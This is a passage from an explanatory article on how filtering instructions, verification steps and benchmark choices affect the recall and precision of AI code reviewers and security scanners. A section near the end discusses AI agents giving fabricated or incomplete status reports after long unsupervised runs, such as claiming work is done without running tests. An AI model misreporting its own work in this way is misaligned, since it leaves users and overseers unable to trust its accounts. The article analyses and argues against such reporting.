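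Anthropic says the prompt also works without a second step. The reader then gets the whole list and has to filter it, using the labels as a guide. If the harness has later steps for verification, merging or ranking, Anthropic advises telling the model explicitly that its job during the search is coverage.

The labels are still only the model's estimates. Models tend to overrate severity, and a coverage prompt doesn't correct this. The prompt gives no confidence threshold that the model could copy, but its third sentence says that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Kudum and colleagues found that telling a model how bad different mistakes are can shift its probability estimates, so this sentence might shift them too.

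### From a list of candidates to a report

Suppose two copies of a model search the login change from the first section and record four candidates between them. The labels are invented.

| Candidate | Confidence | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refresh` saves the session again after logout | 90% | High | Shown |
| A logged-out user's session can come back | 70% | High | Merged with the one above |
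| `parseExpiry` returns 0 for text it can't read | 95% | Low | Confirmed, then left out |
| Nothing in `refresh` catches a failed token request | 50% | Medium | Rejected |

The harness then processes the list in four steps.

1. Merge duplicates. The two session candidates describe one bug in different words, so they become one finding.
2. Verify. A model reads the surrounding code and sees that the caller handles a failed token request, so it rejects that candidate.
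3. Rank. The session bug goes above the `parseExpiry` fault because it is more severe.
4. Cut. The team wants only high and critical findings, so the `parseExpiry` fault stays out of the report.

The cut doesn't need a model. A few lines of Python can do it:

```python
shown = [f for f in findings
         if f["verdict"] != "rejected"
         and f["severity"] in ("high", "critical")]
left_out = [f for f in findings if f not in shown]
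```

The reader gets the same single finding as under "only report serious issues", but the harness keeps the minor one in `left_out` and can add "1 minor finding not shown" to the report. If the team later wants minor findings, it can change the filter without running another search. The filter could also weigh confidence against the harm from each kind of mistake, as in the patch experiment.

A second model could filter the findings instead, which would help if the decision takes judgement, such as whether a bug matters for this particular product. But that model needs its own filtering instruction, and it could misread "keep only important findings" just as the first model could.

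### The stages in Claude's managed Code Review

Anthropic's managed Code Review has the same parts, but it verifies candidates before merging duplicates, so it may check the same bug twice. But if the verifier rejects one searching agent's poor description of a bug, another agent's better description can still pass.

Each finding gets one of three labels: "Important" for a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that predates the change. The system posts comments on the relevant lines and lists every finding in a table on a separate results page. That page ends with a machine-readable count for each label, so a team can apply its own rule for blocking a merge.

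Searching and filtering aren't completely separate. By default, the agents look for bugs that would break production, not for missing tests or formatting preferences. The rules in `REVIEW.md`, which every agent receives, can also affect the search. In Anthropic's example file, one rule allows at most five nits, with the rest counted in the summary as "plus N similar items", so the agent still has to find them. Another lists things under "Do not report", which gives an agent no reason to look for them.

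In the version of Code Review that runs on a programmer's own computer, a single setting controls both effort and the threshold for reporting. At low and medium effort, it reports only the highest-confidence findings, while at higher levels it covers more and includes less certain ones. A team that lowers the effort to save money therefore also raises the reporting threshold.

When Anthropic introduced Code Review, it said that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% before the system to 54% with it. These figures don't measure how many real bugs the system's verification step discards.

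### How losses multiply

The recall of a two-stage review depends on both stages. Pool recall is the share of real problems among the recorded candidates, and delivered recall is the share that reaches the reader:

delivered recall = pool recall × share of real findings that pass the filter

If the search finds 80% of the problems and the filter passes 90% of those, delivered recall is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

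Suppose a program has 100 real problems, and the search records 80 of them along with 120 false alarms. If verification passes 90% of the real findings and 15% of the false ones, the reader gets 72 real findings and 18 false alarms. Precision rises from 40% to 80%, while recall falls from 80% to 72%.

The two-stage review would report many more of the 100 problems than a single-pass review that reports 60, but fewer than one that reports 75. To match 75, its filter would have to pass at least 75 of the 80 real findings, or about 94%.

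Losses compound with each further step. If merging keeps 98% of the real findings, verification keeps 90% of those, and a final cut keeps 90% of what remains, 79% survive all three steps and delivered recall falls to about 64%.

### Models that reject their own correct findings

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured a figure close to the invented 90% on real code. They had models search a production TypeScript program whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. The harness was DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel. After the search, each model rechecked its own findings in a new session, and DeepSec kept only those the model labelled true positives.

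For 12 of the models, with two runs each, Galea Curmi and Wilde also examined the findings that were filtered out. They matched these against a list of confirmed problems. They had a model from a different family review any finding not on the list, and counted it as real only if they could reproduce the fault.

The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 findings. The later review judged 680 of these real, 541 false and 11 uncertain. A model often rejected a duplicate of something it had kept, so fewer than 680 real problems were lost. After merging duplicates, the models had kept 3,979 real problems and lost 455, or about 10%. These totals count a problem once for each model and run that found it.

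The results behind this average differ greatly between models. This table shows seven of the 12 models, and its counts include findings that received no verdict in the recheck.

| Model | Findings not kept | Of these, real | Of these, false | Real problems kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 3 | 98.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 109 | 65 | 43 | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 254 | 189 | 62 | 91.4% |
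| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 161 | 104 | 57 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 122 | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 100 | 66 | 33 | 77.4% |

The study's main comparison covered 24 pairings of a model with a harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had the lowest rate of false security reports, 5.5%, but it also discarded more than a fifth of the real problems it found. A team that looked only at its final reports would have missed that loss. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly as low, at 5.9%, and it discarded less than 2% of the real problems it found, so strict rechecking is not the only way to keep false reports low. For Grok 4.6, the recheck only made the results worse, since all nine findings it removed were real.

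Some of the loss may come from the wording of the recheck prompt, which defined a true positive as a finding that was both real and exploitable. It also told the model that a finding was probably false if it couldn't construct a concrete attack. But DeepSec collects ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and some of these, such as a calculation that gives the wrong result, may be of no use to an attacker. A model that followed the prompt closely could reject such a bug even if it had identified the bug as real.

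DeepSec's search prompt also told the models to "Report only genuine, exploitable vulnerabilities", although elsewhere it asked for notable ordinary bugs. So the models may have left out some candidates before the recheck began, and the 10% doesn't include those.

### An agent that dismissed scanner alerts

Losses from filtering can be much higher than 10%. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave agents alerts from conventional security scanners and asked whether each was a real vulnerability or a false alarm. The scanners had already done the search, so any loss came from the filter.

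Xiong and Zhang tested mainly on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. Four scanners together raised alerts on 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best filter, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness, cut that to 6.3%. But when they ran the same filter on the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. If the unfiltered reports included 80% of the real problems, a filter with that dismissal rate would leave 62%.

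The losses were concentrated in a few kinds of weakness.

| Weakness | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the "secure" setting | 50.0% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

For injection flaws and cross-site scripting, the agent could follow an attacker's input through the code to the place where it does damage, but weak encryption has no such path. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may have dismissed the weak encryption alerts as advice about good practice, or assumed protections that weren't there. If it dismissed them as advice, it was applying a severity rule, although the prompt asked only whether the vulnerability was real.

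Claude Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025, and newer models may do better. But on 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, the same model and harness wrongly dismissed only one of 28 real vulnerabilities and correctly dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms. A filter's loss rate on one kind of problem therefore doesn't reliably predict its loss rate on another.

Results also depended on the model and harness. On alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness recognized 28 of 30 false alarms but also dismissed 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek Chat in the same harness dismissed none of 19 real vulnerabilities but recognized only 12 of 31 false alarms. These samples are small, but a team that measured only how many false alarms the filter removed would have picked GPT-5. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting such agents suppress alerts automatically and recommend using them to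 support a human decision.

### Who has to prove the case

Filters also differ in how they handle findings they can't confirm or refute. In one variant of the C and C++ test, Xiong and Zhang stopped the agent from opening other files. The agent then dismissed none of the 28 real vulnerabilities but reached no verdict on 16. A harness would have lost those 16 if it showed only confirmed findings, but not if it removed only refuted ones.

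*OpenCodeReview* takes the second approach. After the search of a file, its harness runs a separate "reflection" step, in which the same model receives only the changed lines and the comments on them, not the other files that the searching agent read. The model may delete a comment only if the changed lines directly contradict it. It must keep comments that depend on code elsewhere in the program, because the searching agent may have found evidence outside the changed lines. The model can't add or rewrite comments, and the harness keeps every comment if it can't read the model's reply.

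The designers write that this step improves precision and preserves recall, but they didn't test the harness without it. They did report how the harness performs with an older and a newer model, alongside results for Claude Code's own review command.

| Harness | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 17.9% |
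| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 28.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 14.1% |

With Opus 4.8, OpenCodeReview made 465 comments instead of 889 and matched 176 known issues instead of 301. Precision rose and recall fell, as Anthropic tells teams to expect when they move a newer model into an older harness. The reflection step is unlikely to be the main cause, because recall fell even further in Claude Code. The results count only the comments that remained after reflection, so they don't show whether Opus 4.8 noticed fewer issues or noticed them and didn't comment.

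### Silent and disclosed drops

A filter's mistakes do less harm if the reader can find out what it removed. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source security harnesses and separated silent drops from disclosed ones. A drop is disclosed if something the user receives, such as the report, a pull request comment, or a results file mentioned in the documentation, names the missing item or gives a count of skipped items that the user can trace to it. All other drops are silent, including those that appear only in a log or only as a lower total.

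Claude Code Security Review, a GitHub tool from Anthropic, removes findings about documentation files from its pull-request comments but writes them to a results file, along with the reason for removing them. Evron counts the removal as disclosed, although the rule behind it may be wrong.

Several verification steps dropped real findings silently:

- The harness raptor, which Evron helps maintain, downgraded a finding if only the language model supported it and no other analysis tool agreed. In PHP code there was often no other tool to agree. A confident finding could vanish this way, while one that the model had marked merely "suspicious" would have gone into the report.
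- RepoAudit asked a model whether the program could actually reach a suspected bug, and wrote a report only if the answer was yes. A wrong "no" left no trace.
- The harness ai-sast accepted a finding only if the model's reply began with "TRUE". In iris, a reply that the program couldn't parse became an empty result. In both, a formatting error had the same effect as a verdict that the code was safe.

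Merging can lose findings too. DeepSec compared new findings with stored ones by type and title. If a bug that someone had marked as fixed came back, the harness treated the new finding as a duplicate, kept the status "fixed" and left the bug out of the report.

Evron chose the 12 harnesses as illustrations and didn't measure how often such losses occur. He confirmed the raptor case in six complete runs with a model, but most of the other examples come from reading the source code. He told the maintainers about the faults before publication, and many no longer exist.

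In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the recheck left 118 findings without a verdict, and DeepSec didn't keep them. The published totals imply that 97 of these described real problems, though some may have duplicated findings that the models had kept.

Evron recommends recording errors and unreadable replies as "not analyzed" rather than as clean, and listing every removed finding with the reason for its removal. He also suggests using agreement between tools to rank findings, not to remove them. In the login example, "1 minor finding not shown" would count as disclosure if the reader could tell which finding it referred to, for example by following a link to the full list.

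### Verification on a model that checks its own work

A coverage prompt produces more candidates, and a model has to read code to check each one. Anthropic says a managed Code Review costs $15 to $25 on average, and more when more issues need verification. In the alert study by Xiong and Zhang, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent used about 131,000 tokens and cost $0.15 per alert. At that rate, verifying the 200 candidates in the earlier example would cost about $30. The cheapest setup in the study, DeepSeek Chat in a single-pass harness, cost less than a third of a cent per alert.

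Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 seems to give contradictory advice about separate passes. It tells teams to ask the model to report everything and "filter in a separate pass". It also says that Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so teams should delete instructions to verify and older harness steps that add separate verification. Anthropic says these instructions and steps waste tokens and that removing them doesn't lower quality, but it gives no figures.

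The two pieces of advice are compatible if filtering and verification are separate steps. Filtering uses the findings' existing labels, and ordinary code can do it at almost no cost. In verification, a model rereads the program to decide whether a finding is real. A team can use a coverage prompt with Opus 5, let the model check its findings as it searches, and then merge duplicates and filter the results in code.

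They do conflict in the kind of harness the Opus 4.8 prompt describes, where the only filter is a verification step. Self-checking can also leave the list in a two-stage review incomplete, because Opus 5 may never list a candidate it rejects while checking its own work. A team that wants a complete record therefore has to ask for rejected candidates as well.

The recheck data give some support to Anthropic's claim about Opus 5. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the recheck removed 43 of Opus 5's false findings and 65 real ones, some of them duplicates. Based on the published rates, about 90 false or unresolved findings remained. The recheck thus removed perhaps a third of the errors and 7% of the real problems.

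The review that exposed those remaining errors used a model from a different family and tried to reproduce the faults, whereas Opus 5 rechecked its own work under a prompt that allowed only reading. This suggests that a verification step is more likely to be worth adding if it uses a different model or can run the code.

Commercial reviewers still use a verification step. CodeRabbit notes that Opus 5 verifies its own work unasked, but the comments CodeRabbit counted when testing the model had also gone through a separate verification step. Anthropic's managed Code Review has such a step too, though the model that performs it is undocumented. A team unsure whether it needs verification can save one list of candidate findings and compare the reports produced with and without the step, which costs far less than running two full reviews.

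## Measuring recall when findings have been filtered

A saved list of candidates also helps a team work out why a reviewer's recall is low. In the invented comparison from the first section, the newer model reported 6 of the 20 defects in a code change, a recall of 30%. A much weaker model that noticed only those 6 defects and reported them all would have the same recall. The team can't tell from recall alone whether it has the weaker model, which it should replace, or the newer one, which only needs a different prompt.

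A team needs both pool recall and delivered recall to distinguish issues the reviewer missed from issues that were filtered out. Pool recall is the share of real issues that appear among the recorded candidates, and delivered recall is the share that appear in the findings that reach the reader.

| | Older model | Newer model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool recall | 12/20 = 60% | 16/20 = 80% | 6/20 = 30% |
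| Share of recorded defects reported | 10/12 = 83% | 6/16 = 38% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Delivered recall | 10/20 = 50% | 6/20 = 30% | 6/20 = 30% |

The newer model's delivered recall is 20 points lower than the older model's, which looks like a regression, but its pool recall is 20 points higher.

Pool recall counts only the issues the model wrote down, which may be fewer than it found. If the newer model also applied the instruction to "only report serious issues" to its list of candidates, the pool would shrink too, and the team might wrongly conclude that the model had searched less.

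### Where Kodus lost its bugs

The most detailed public figures on both kinds of recall come from *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall*, in which the vendor Kodus describes its own AI code reviewer. Kodus at first scored only the comments the reviewer posted. It then changed its benchmark, which has 136 known bugs from five repositories, to save the candidate findings before the delivery filters ran.

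In one experiment, Kodus made Gemini Flash inspect more of each pull request. Pool recall rose from 37.4% to 52.9%, but the number of known bugs that reached the reader fell from 34 to 31. If both runs covered all 136 bugs, the pool grew from about 51 known bugs to 72, while the share of them that reached the reader fell from two-thirds to 43%. Results varied by about six bugs between Kodus's runs, so the drop from 34 to 31 could be chance, but the pool grew by much more than that. Someone reading only the posted comments would have concluded that the deeper search found nothing more.

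The saved records showed bugs disappearing at four points:

- **Search.** In the largest group of misses, the model often read the faulty line and didn't recognize the bug. In one case it followed a web address supplied by a user to Ruby's `Kernel#open`, but didn't realize that this function can make network requests.
- **Verification.** The verifier dropped findings that it couldn't confirm, including seven serious ones in a single run. When Kodus required a concrete reason to reject a finding, delivered recall roughly doubled.
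- **Posting.** A comment has to attach to a changed line. The harness silently dropped approved findings that pointed elsewhere, and fixing this recovered 11 known bugs in one evaluation.
- **Severity filter.** In one review outside the benchmark, the model raised ten findings and the reader received none. The severity classifier had broken and returned nothing, so the harness rated every finding "medium", and the threshold was "high".

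A reader who sees only the review can't distinguish the last case from one where the model followed the instruction to "only report high-severity issues" on a change with only moderate bugs, or from one where the change had no bugs.

Kodus recommends measuring a change at the stage it affects, so a new search prompt is measured by the pool of candidate findings it produces, and a new verifier by which findings go in and which come out. A filtering instruction in a single-pass prompt could affect any stage, so a team has to measure both the pool and the report to know its effect.

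### How deleting findings raises precision

Suppose the newer model in the invented comparison recorded 4 false candidates along with its 16 real ones. Its precision before filtering was 16/20, or 80%. It then reported 6 of the real candidates and 1 of the false ones, so its precision rose to 86%, but 10 of the 13 candidates it left out were real.

A filter raises precision whenever the findings it deletes include a smaller share of real ones than the whole list does. Here, 77% of the deleted findings were real, compared with 80% of the whole list. The more precise the original list, the more real findings a filter can delete while still raising precision.

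Kodus measured a case of this. It had several verifiers try to refute each candidate and kept those that survived a majority vote.

| | Before the vote | After the vote | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bugs | 83 | 52 | 31 |
| False positives | 294 | 159 | 135 |
| Precision | 22.0% | 24.6% | |

The vote removed 37% of the known bugs and raised precision by less than three points. F1 against the full list of 136 bugs fell from 32% to 30%, but a vendor that published only precision could truthfully report an improvement.

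Kwon (2026) argues in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that precision can be interpreted only alongside how often the reviewer was wrong to delete a finding. The reported error rate covers only the findings a reviewer kept, so it leaves out the real defects it dropped, which also affect the user. Two reviewers can therefore have the same precision even if one dropped nothing and the other dropped half of the hard bugs.

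Kwon's only example for this argument is an anecdote. When Kwon's review pipeline began to require that models from different families agree on a finding, its error rate fell, and so did its yield, from 8 findings to 6. But the argument is based on arithmetic, and Kodus's vote shows that the effect occurs in practice.

Kwon's remedy is to treat a review as unfinished until someone or something has checked what it dropped. Kwon faults the OpenCodeReview harness by this standard because its reflection step, though biased towards keeping comments, leaves no list, count or log of those it deletes.

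For the newer model, a fair summary would be "precision 86%, 13 candidates deleted, 10 of them real". If a filter deletes thousands of candidates, a team can estimate how many were real by checking a random sample. The summary should also include the severity of the deleted defects, because the count is the same whether the filter deleted ten typos or ten security holes.

### What the reference list includes

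Recall also depends on which defects the evaluator puts in the answer key. Here are the two invented reports again, scored once against all 20 defects and once against the 5 serious ones. With the shorter key, a correct report of a minor defect counts as a false alarm.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| **All 20 defects** | | |
| Recall | 50% | 30% |
| Precision | 67% | 86% |
| F1 | 57% | 44% |
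| **Only the 5 serious defects** | | |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Precision | 27% | 71% |
| F1 | 40% | 83% |

Scoring against the full list penalizes the newer model for doing what the prompt asked. Scoring against the short list gives it perfect recall, and the ten real defects it left out don't affect any score. Neither list is wrong, but an evaluator who uses only one can make either model score higher by choosing which list to use.

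Published lists often mix serious and minor issues without any indication that they do. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, examined a list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests, which several vendors have used. Six of the issues were missed by all 20 tools they tracked, and four of those six were minor style issues that experienced reviewers would usually skip. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a list penalizes any tool whose severity threshold differs from its annotators'.

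The list also has gaps. In 41 places, at least three independent tools raised the same concern, but the list had no entry there. Some of these concerns were real bugs, such as an off-by-one error that ten tools reported. Others were correct but minor, and the annotators may have left them out on purpose.

Gaps like these lower measured precision. Zhang and colleagues write that they also inflate recall, but that depends on how many of the missing issues the reviewer found. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 of the 136 listed issues, or 44%, and all 41 missing ones are real. Its recall on the full list would be 40% if it also found 10 of the missing issues, and 51% if it found 30. Measured recall may therefore be too low for a reviewer that reports many minor issues and too high for one that follows a severity instruction.

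Precision can also look much too low when the list of known bugs includes only those that maintainers fixed. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) built its list from 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months. None of the ten models tested had a precision above 8.1% against this list. But a panel of models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed.

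In that study, recall rose with the number of findings (correlation 0.94). GPT-5.6 Luna filed 2,027 findings at its lowest effort setting and 6,636 at its highest, and its recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3% while its precision stayed near 7%. An instruction that cut the length of a report by two-thirds could plausibly reduce recall by a similar proportion, unless the shorter report happened to keep the bugs that maintainers care about.

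*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) avoids the problem by not reporting precision, on the grounds that an unmatched comment may well be correct. That is honest, but readers can't tell how many false alarms came with the reported recall.

Another option is the larger benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, which uses what developers did after each of about 500,000 reviews instead of a fixed list of issues. A suggestion is a true positive if the developer acted on it, and a miss is something the developer fixed that the tool hadn't mentioned. Most of the team works for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two members work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.

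This method is better for measuring precision than for studying filtering. If a reviewer leaves out a defect and the developer doesn't notice it either, the defect is never counted. Suppose that in the invented comparison the developer fixes everything the reviewer reports and spots two more defects without help. The older model's recall would then be 10/12, or 83%, and the newer model's 6/8, or 75%. Both figures are far above the true recall, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to about 8.

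### Counting serious defects for more

A severity-weighted F1 is a compromise between the long list and the short one. Kumar and colleagues weight critical findings at 4, high at 2, medium at 1 and low at 0.5. For example, suppose two reviewers examine a change with eight defects, and the second has been told to report only serious issues.

| Defects in the change | Total weight | Unfiltered reviewer | Filtered reviewer |
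|---|---|---|---|
| 1 critical | 4 | Missed | Reported |
| 1 high | 2 | Reported | Reported |
| 2 medium | 2 | Reported | Left out |
| 4 low | 2 | Reported | Left out |
| False alarms | | 1, rated medium | None |

Without weights, the unfiltered reviewer has 7 true positives, 1 false positive and 1 miss, for an F1 of 88%. The filtered reviewer has 2 true positives and 6 misses, for an F1 of 40%. With weights, each reviewer has true positives worth 6 and misses worth 4:

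unfiltered: 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 1 + 4) = 71%

filtered: 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 0 + 4) = 75%

The ranking reverses, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

Weighting reduces the penalty for obeying the instruction but doesn't remove it. The filtered reviewer did what it was told, and its weighted recall is still only 60%. The unfiltered reviewer also has a weighted recall of 60%, although it missed the one critical bug. Calculating recall separately for each severity level would show this difference. The filtered reviewer would score 100% on critical defects and 0% on medium and low ones, while the unfiltered reviewer would score 0% on critical defects and 100% on medium and low ones.

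The weights also introduce the grading errors described earlier. A false alarm has no true severity, so a scorer might use the rating the reviewer gave it. If the unfiltered reviewer had rated its false alarm critical, its weighted F1 would be 60%.

### Strict and lenient judges

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira and colleagues also tested how much instructions affect the judge, the model that matches findings to the list. They had three models judge the same set of GPT-5.2 comments under a "balanced", a "strict" and a "lenient" prompt. The judge decided whether each comment identified the known defect, made another valid point, or was noise.

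| Judge | Prompt | Known defects found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Balanced | 26.4% | 81.7% |
| | Strict | 25.9% | 38.2% |
| | Lenient | 27.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Balanced | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| | Strict | 24.7% | 94.3% |
| | Lenient | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Balanced | 29.3% | 77.8% |
| | Strict | 21.8% | 41.1% |
| | Lenient | 26.4% | 15.4% |

The share of known defects found ranged from 22% to 31%. The share of useful comments, the closest measure here to precision, ranged from 15% to 99%. If a team changed its judge's prompt between two tests, this second figure could halve without any change in the reviewer.

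The prompts' names are also misleading, because all three judges accepted fewer comments under the lenient prompt than under the balanced one. This is probably because the balanced prompt tells the judge to call a comment noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful, while the lenient prompt only asks for generosity in general terms. Judges seem to be as sensitive as reviewers to how a threshold is worded.

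Comparisons are more reliable when the judge and prompt stay the same. When GPT-5.2 criticized and revised its own review, its recall of known defects rose by about 3 to 9 points under all nine combinations of judge and prompt. But the revision prompt also told the model to keep doubtful issues, so the gain may have come from the second look, the lower threshold for reporting, or both.

A team can test its judge before relying on it. Kwon took real findings, changed a detail in each to make it false (a location, a number, or which version of the code had the fault), and mixed them with unaltered ones. The judge, a Qwen model, rejected all 12 false findings, accepted 11 of the 12 real ones and gave no verdict on the last. Because the sample is small, Kwon puts the lower bound for the judge's true detection rate at 75%.

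### A test that a team could run

A team can find out how a filtering instruction affects its reviewer by running the reviewer with and without the instruction and changing nothing else.

1. Collect about 20 past code changes with known defects, including minor ones. Have people grade the severity of each defect before any model sees the code.
2. Write two prompts that differ in one line, such as "Only report high-severity issues." Both should ask for the same output format and for a separate list of every candidate the model considered, with a severity, a confidence and a reason for leaving it out.
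3. Use the same model, effort setting and tools for both prompts.
4. Run each prompt at least five times on each change, alternating between the two so that both are equally exposed to any change on the provider's side.
5. Have one judge, with one prompt, match the candidates and the reported findings to the known defects. The judge shouldn't know which prompt produced them.
6. Calculate pool and delivered recall separately for serious and minor defects.

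The repeats are necessary because reviews vary so much from run to run. Snyk (2026) ran identical security reviews five times each for an earlier benchmark, VulnBench JS 1.0. Of 161 distinct findings that weren't on the benchmark's reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five. Findings that matched the list were more consistent across runs.

Saving the exact prompt the model received is also worthwhile. Kodus once ran a benchmark overnight without the change it meant to test, because a setting had never reached the program. In another experiment, it gave its reviewer a new tool and saw no improvement, then found that the model had never used it in about 600 tool calls.

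At Kodus's costs of $0.29 to $1.16 per pull request, the 200 reviews would cost $58 to $232. Asking for a list of candidates may itself change how the model reviews, so a few extra runs without that request would be a useful check.

Suppose the 20 changes contain 20 serious and 40 minor defects, and a defect counts as reported or recorded if it appears in at least three of the five runs. These results are invented:

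| Defects | With both prompts | Only without the line | Only with the line | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, in the report | 14 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Minor, in the report | 4 | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| Minor, among the candidates | 18 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

With the added line, delivered recall on minor defects falls from 19/40 (48%) to 5/40 (13%), while pool recall on the same defects hardly changes, from 22/40 (55%) to 21/40 (53%). Delivered recall on serious defects falls from 80% to 75%.

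McNemar's test shows which of these differences could easily be due to chance. It uses only the defects on which the prompts disagree. If the line had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. For minor defects in the report, the split is 15 to 1. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction if the line had no effect, is 2 × (1 + 16) / 2¹⁶, or about 0.0005. For the candidates, the split is 4 to 3, which is as even as seven disagreements can be, so the p-value is 1.

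This pattern would mean that the model still found the minor defects but left them out of its report. The candidate list would then show whether the model rated them as before and still withheld them, or had come to rate them differently.

The result for serious defects is inconclusive. With only three disagreements, the p-value can't go below 0.25, even if all three point the same way. Getting below the usual 0.05 threshold requires at least six disagreements, all in one direction. A team mainly worried about losing serious bugs therefore needs a test set with many more serious bugs.

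McNemar's test also assumes that the disagreements are independent, but those about defects in the same code change may not be. If all 16 disagreements about minor defects came from four changes, it would be safer to count each change once. If all four changes then differed in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.125.

In Kwon's test, one version of the pipeline found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24, which gives a p-value of 0.017 if the runs are independent. But they weren't independent, because each version ran three times on each of eight files. Counting each file as one observation raised the p-value to 0.0625, and Kwon no longer claims a difference between the versions. Kwon estimates that a test like this needs 12 to 25 files, depending on how often one version beats the other, and that more repeats on the same eight files can't make up for having too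 few files.

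## Review of a model's own work and of written text

In almost all the tests described so far, a model reviewed code that someone else wrote. People also give filtering instructions to models that report on their own work, screen research papers or check translations.

### Corrections and progress reports

Claude Opus 5 points out mistakes in its own earlier statements more often than previous models, which can annoy users. Anthropic suggests telling the model to point out an error only if it would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions, and to fix any other slip and move on "without noting it."

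This is a fairly concrete severity rule because it specifies which consequences qualify. It also does less damage than a filter on a code review, because the model still fixes the small errors. The user gets shorter messages and loses only the mention of those errors.

But the model has to judge what matters to the user, and it may lack the information to do so. Suppose it states that two places in a program call `refresh`, then finds a third. If all three handle a failed request, the model's conclusion still holds and it has no reason to mention the third. But a user who has already planned to replace the function in two places will miss the third. The user also learns less about how reliable the model is. Someone who had seen five small corrections in an hour would probably check the next claim.

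Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends nearly the opposite for long unsupervised runs. It says the model should check each claim in a progress report against tool output, report failed tests with their output, and mention any step it skipped. Anthropic writes that this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its testing, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but gives no figures.

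This instruction also contains a filter, because it limits the report to work the model has evidence for. On its own, that limit would be a confidence rule, and unverified work would disappear from the report. The same sentence prevents this by requiring the model to state explicitly what it hasn't verified. This makes the report longer, and a user who sees ten harmless skipped steps listed every day may stop reading, as developers do with nitpicks.

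The Fable 5 guide also suggests a brevity instruction to leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next. The two instructions could conflict if the model skips a slow test and considers it irrelevant, because one requires the model to mention the test and the other requires it to leave the test out. A team can avoid this by exempting failures and skipped steps from the brevity instruction.

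### Silence after a self-review

Suppose a model ends a long run with the message "The login fix is done." At least four things could have happened:

- It ran all the tests and they passed.
- One test failed, and the model decided that the failure had nothing to do with its change.
- It found a mistake of its own and repaired it.
- It never ran the tests.

If a model reports no problems, a user will probably assume it found none, because people expect to hear about problems. When a model reviews someone else's code, other reviewers may catch what it leaves out, but after a long unattended run, the model's message may be the only account of the work that anyone reads.

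Anthropic advises against asking Opus 5 to verify its work, and users who haven't asked for a check are even less likely to notice when its result is missing. They would know what was checked if the model wrote a line such as "12 of the 14 login tests pass, and I didn't run the other two."

Models also make mistakes when they check their own work. In the security study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, models that rechecked their own findings discarded about 10% of the real problems. Anthropic writes in the Fable 5 guide that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-critique. To save money, however, its sample prompt for Opus 5 tells the model not to use subagents to double-check its work.

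### OpenAI's critic model

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, measures what happens when a model writes more in its critiques of another model's work. The critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in ChatGPT's answers, mainly in code. For the training examples, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them as if they had caught them in a review. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but it also produced nitpicks and reported bugs that did not exist.

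OpenAI could adjust this balance without retraining the model. The system wrote many critiques of the same code and picked the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human preference + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favored longer critiques, which caught more of the inserted bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

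The bonus affected which critique the system chose, not what the prompt asked for, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to a filtering instruction. GPT-4's error rates are also long out of date. But the trade-off remains, and OpenAI's later code reviewer, Codex, favors short reports by default.

### Screening papers for systematic reviews

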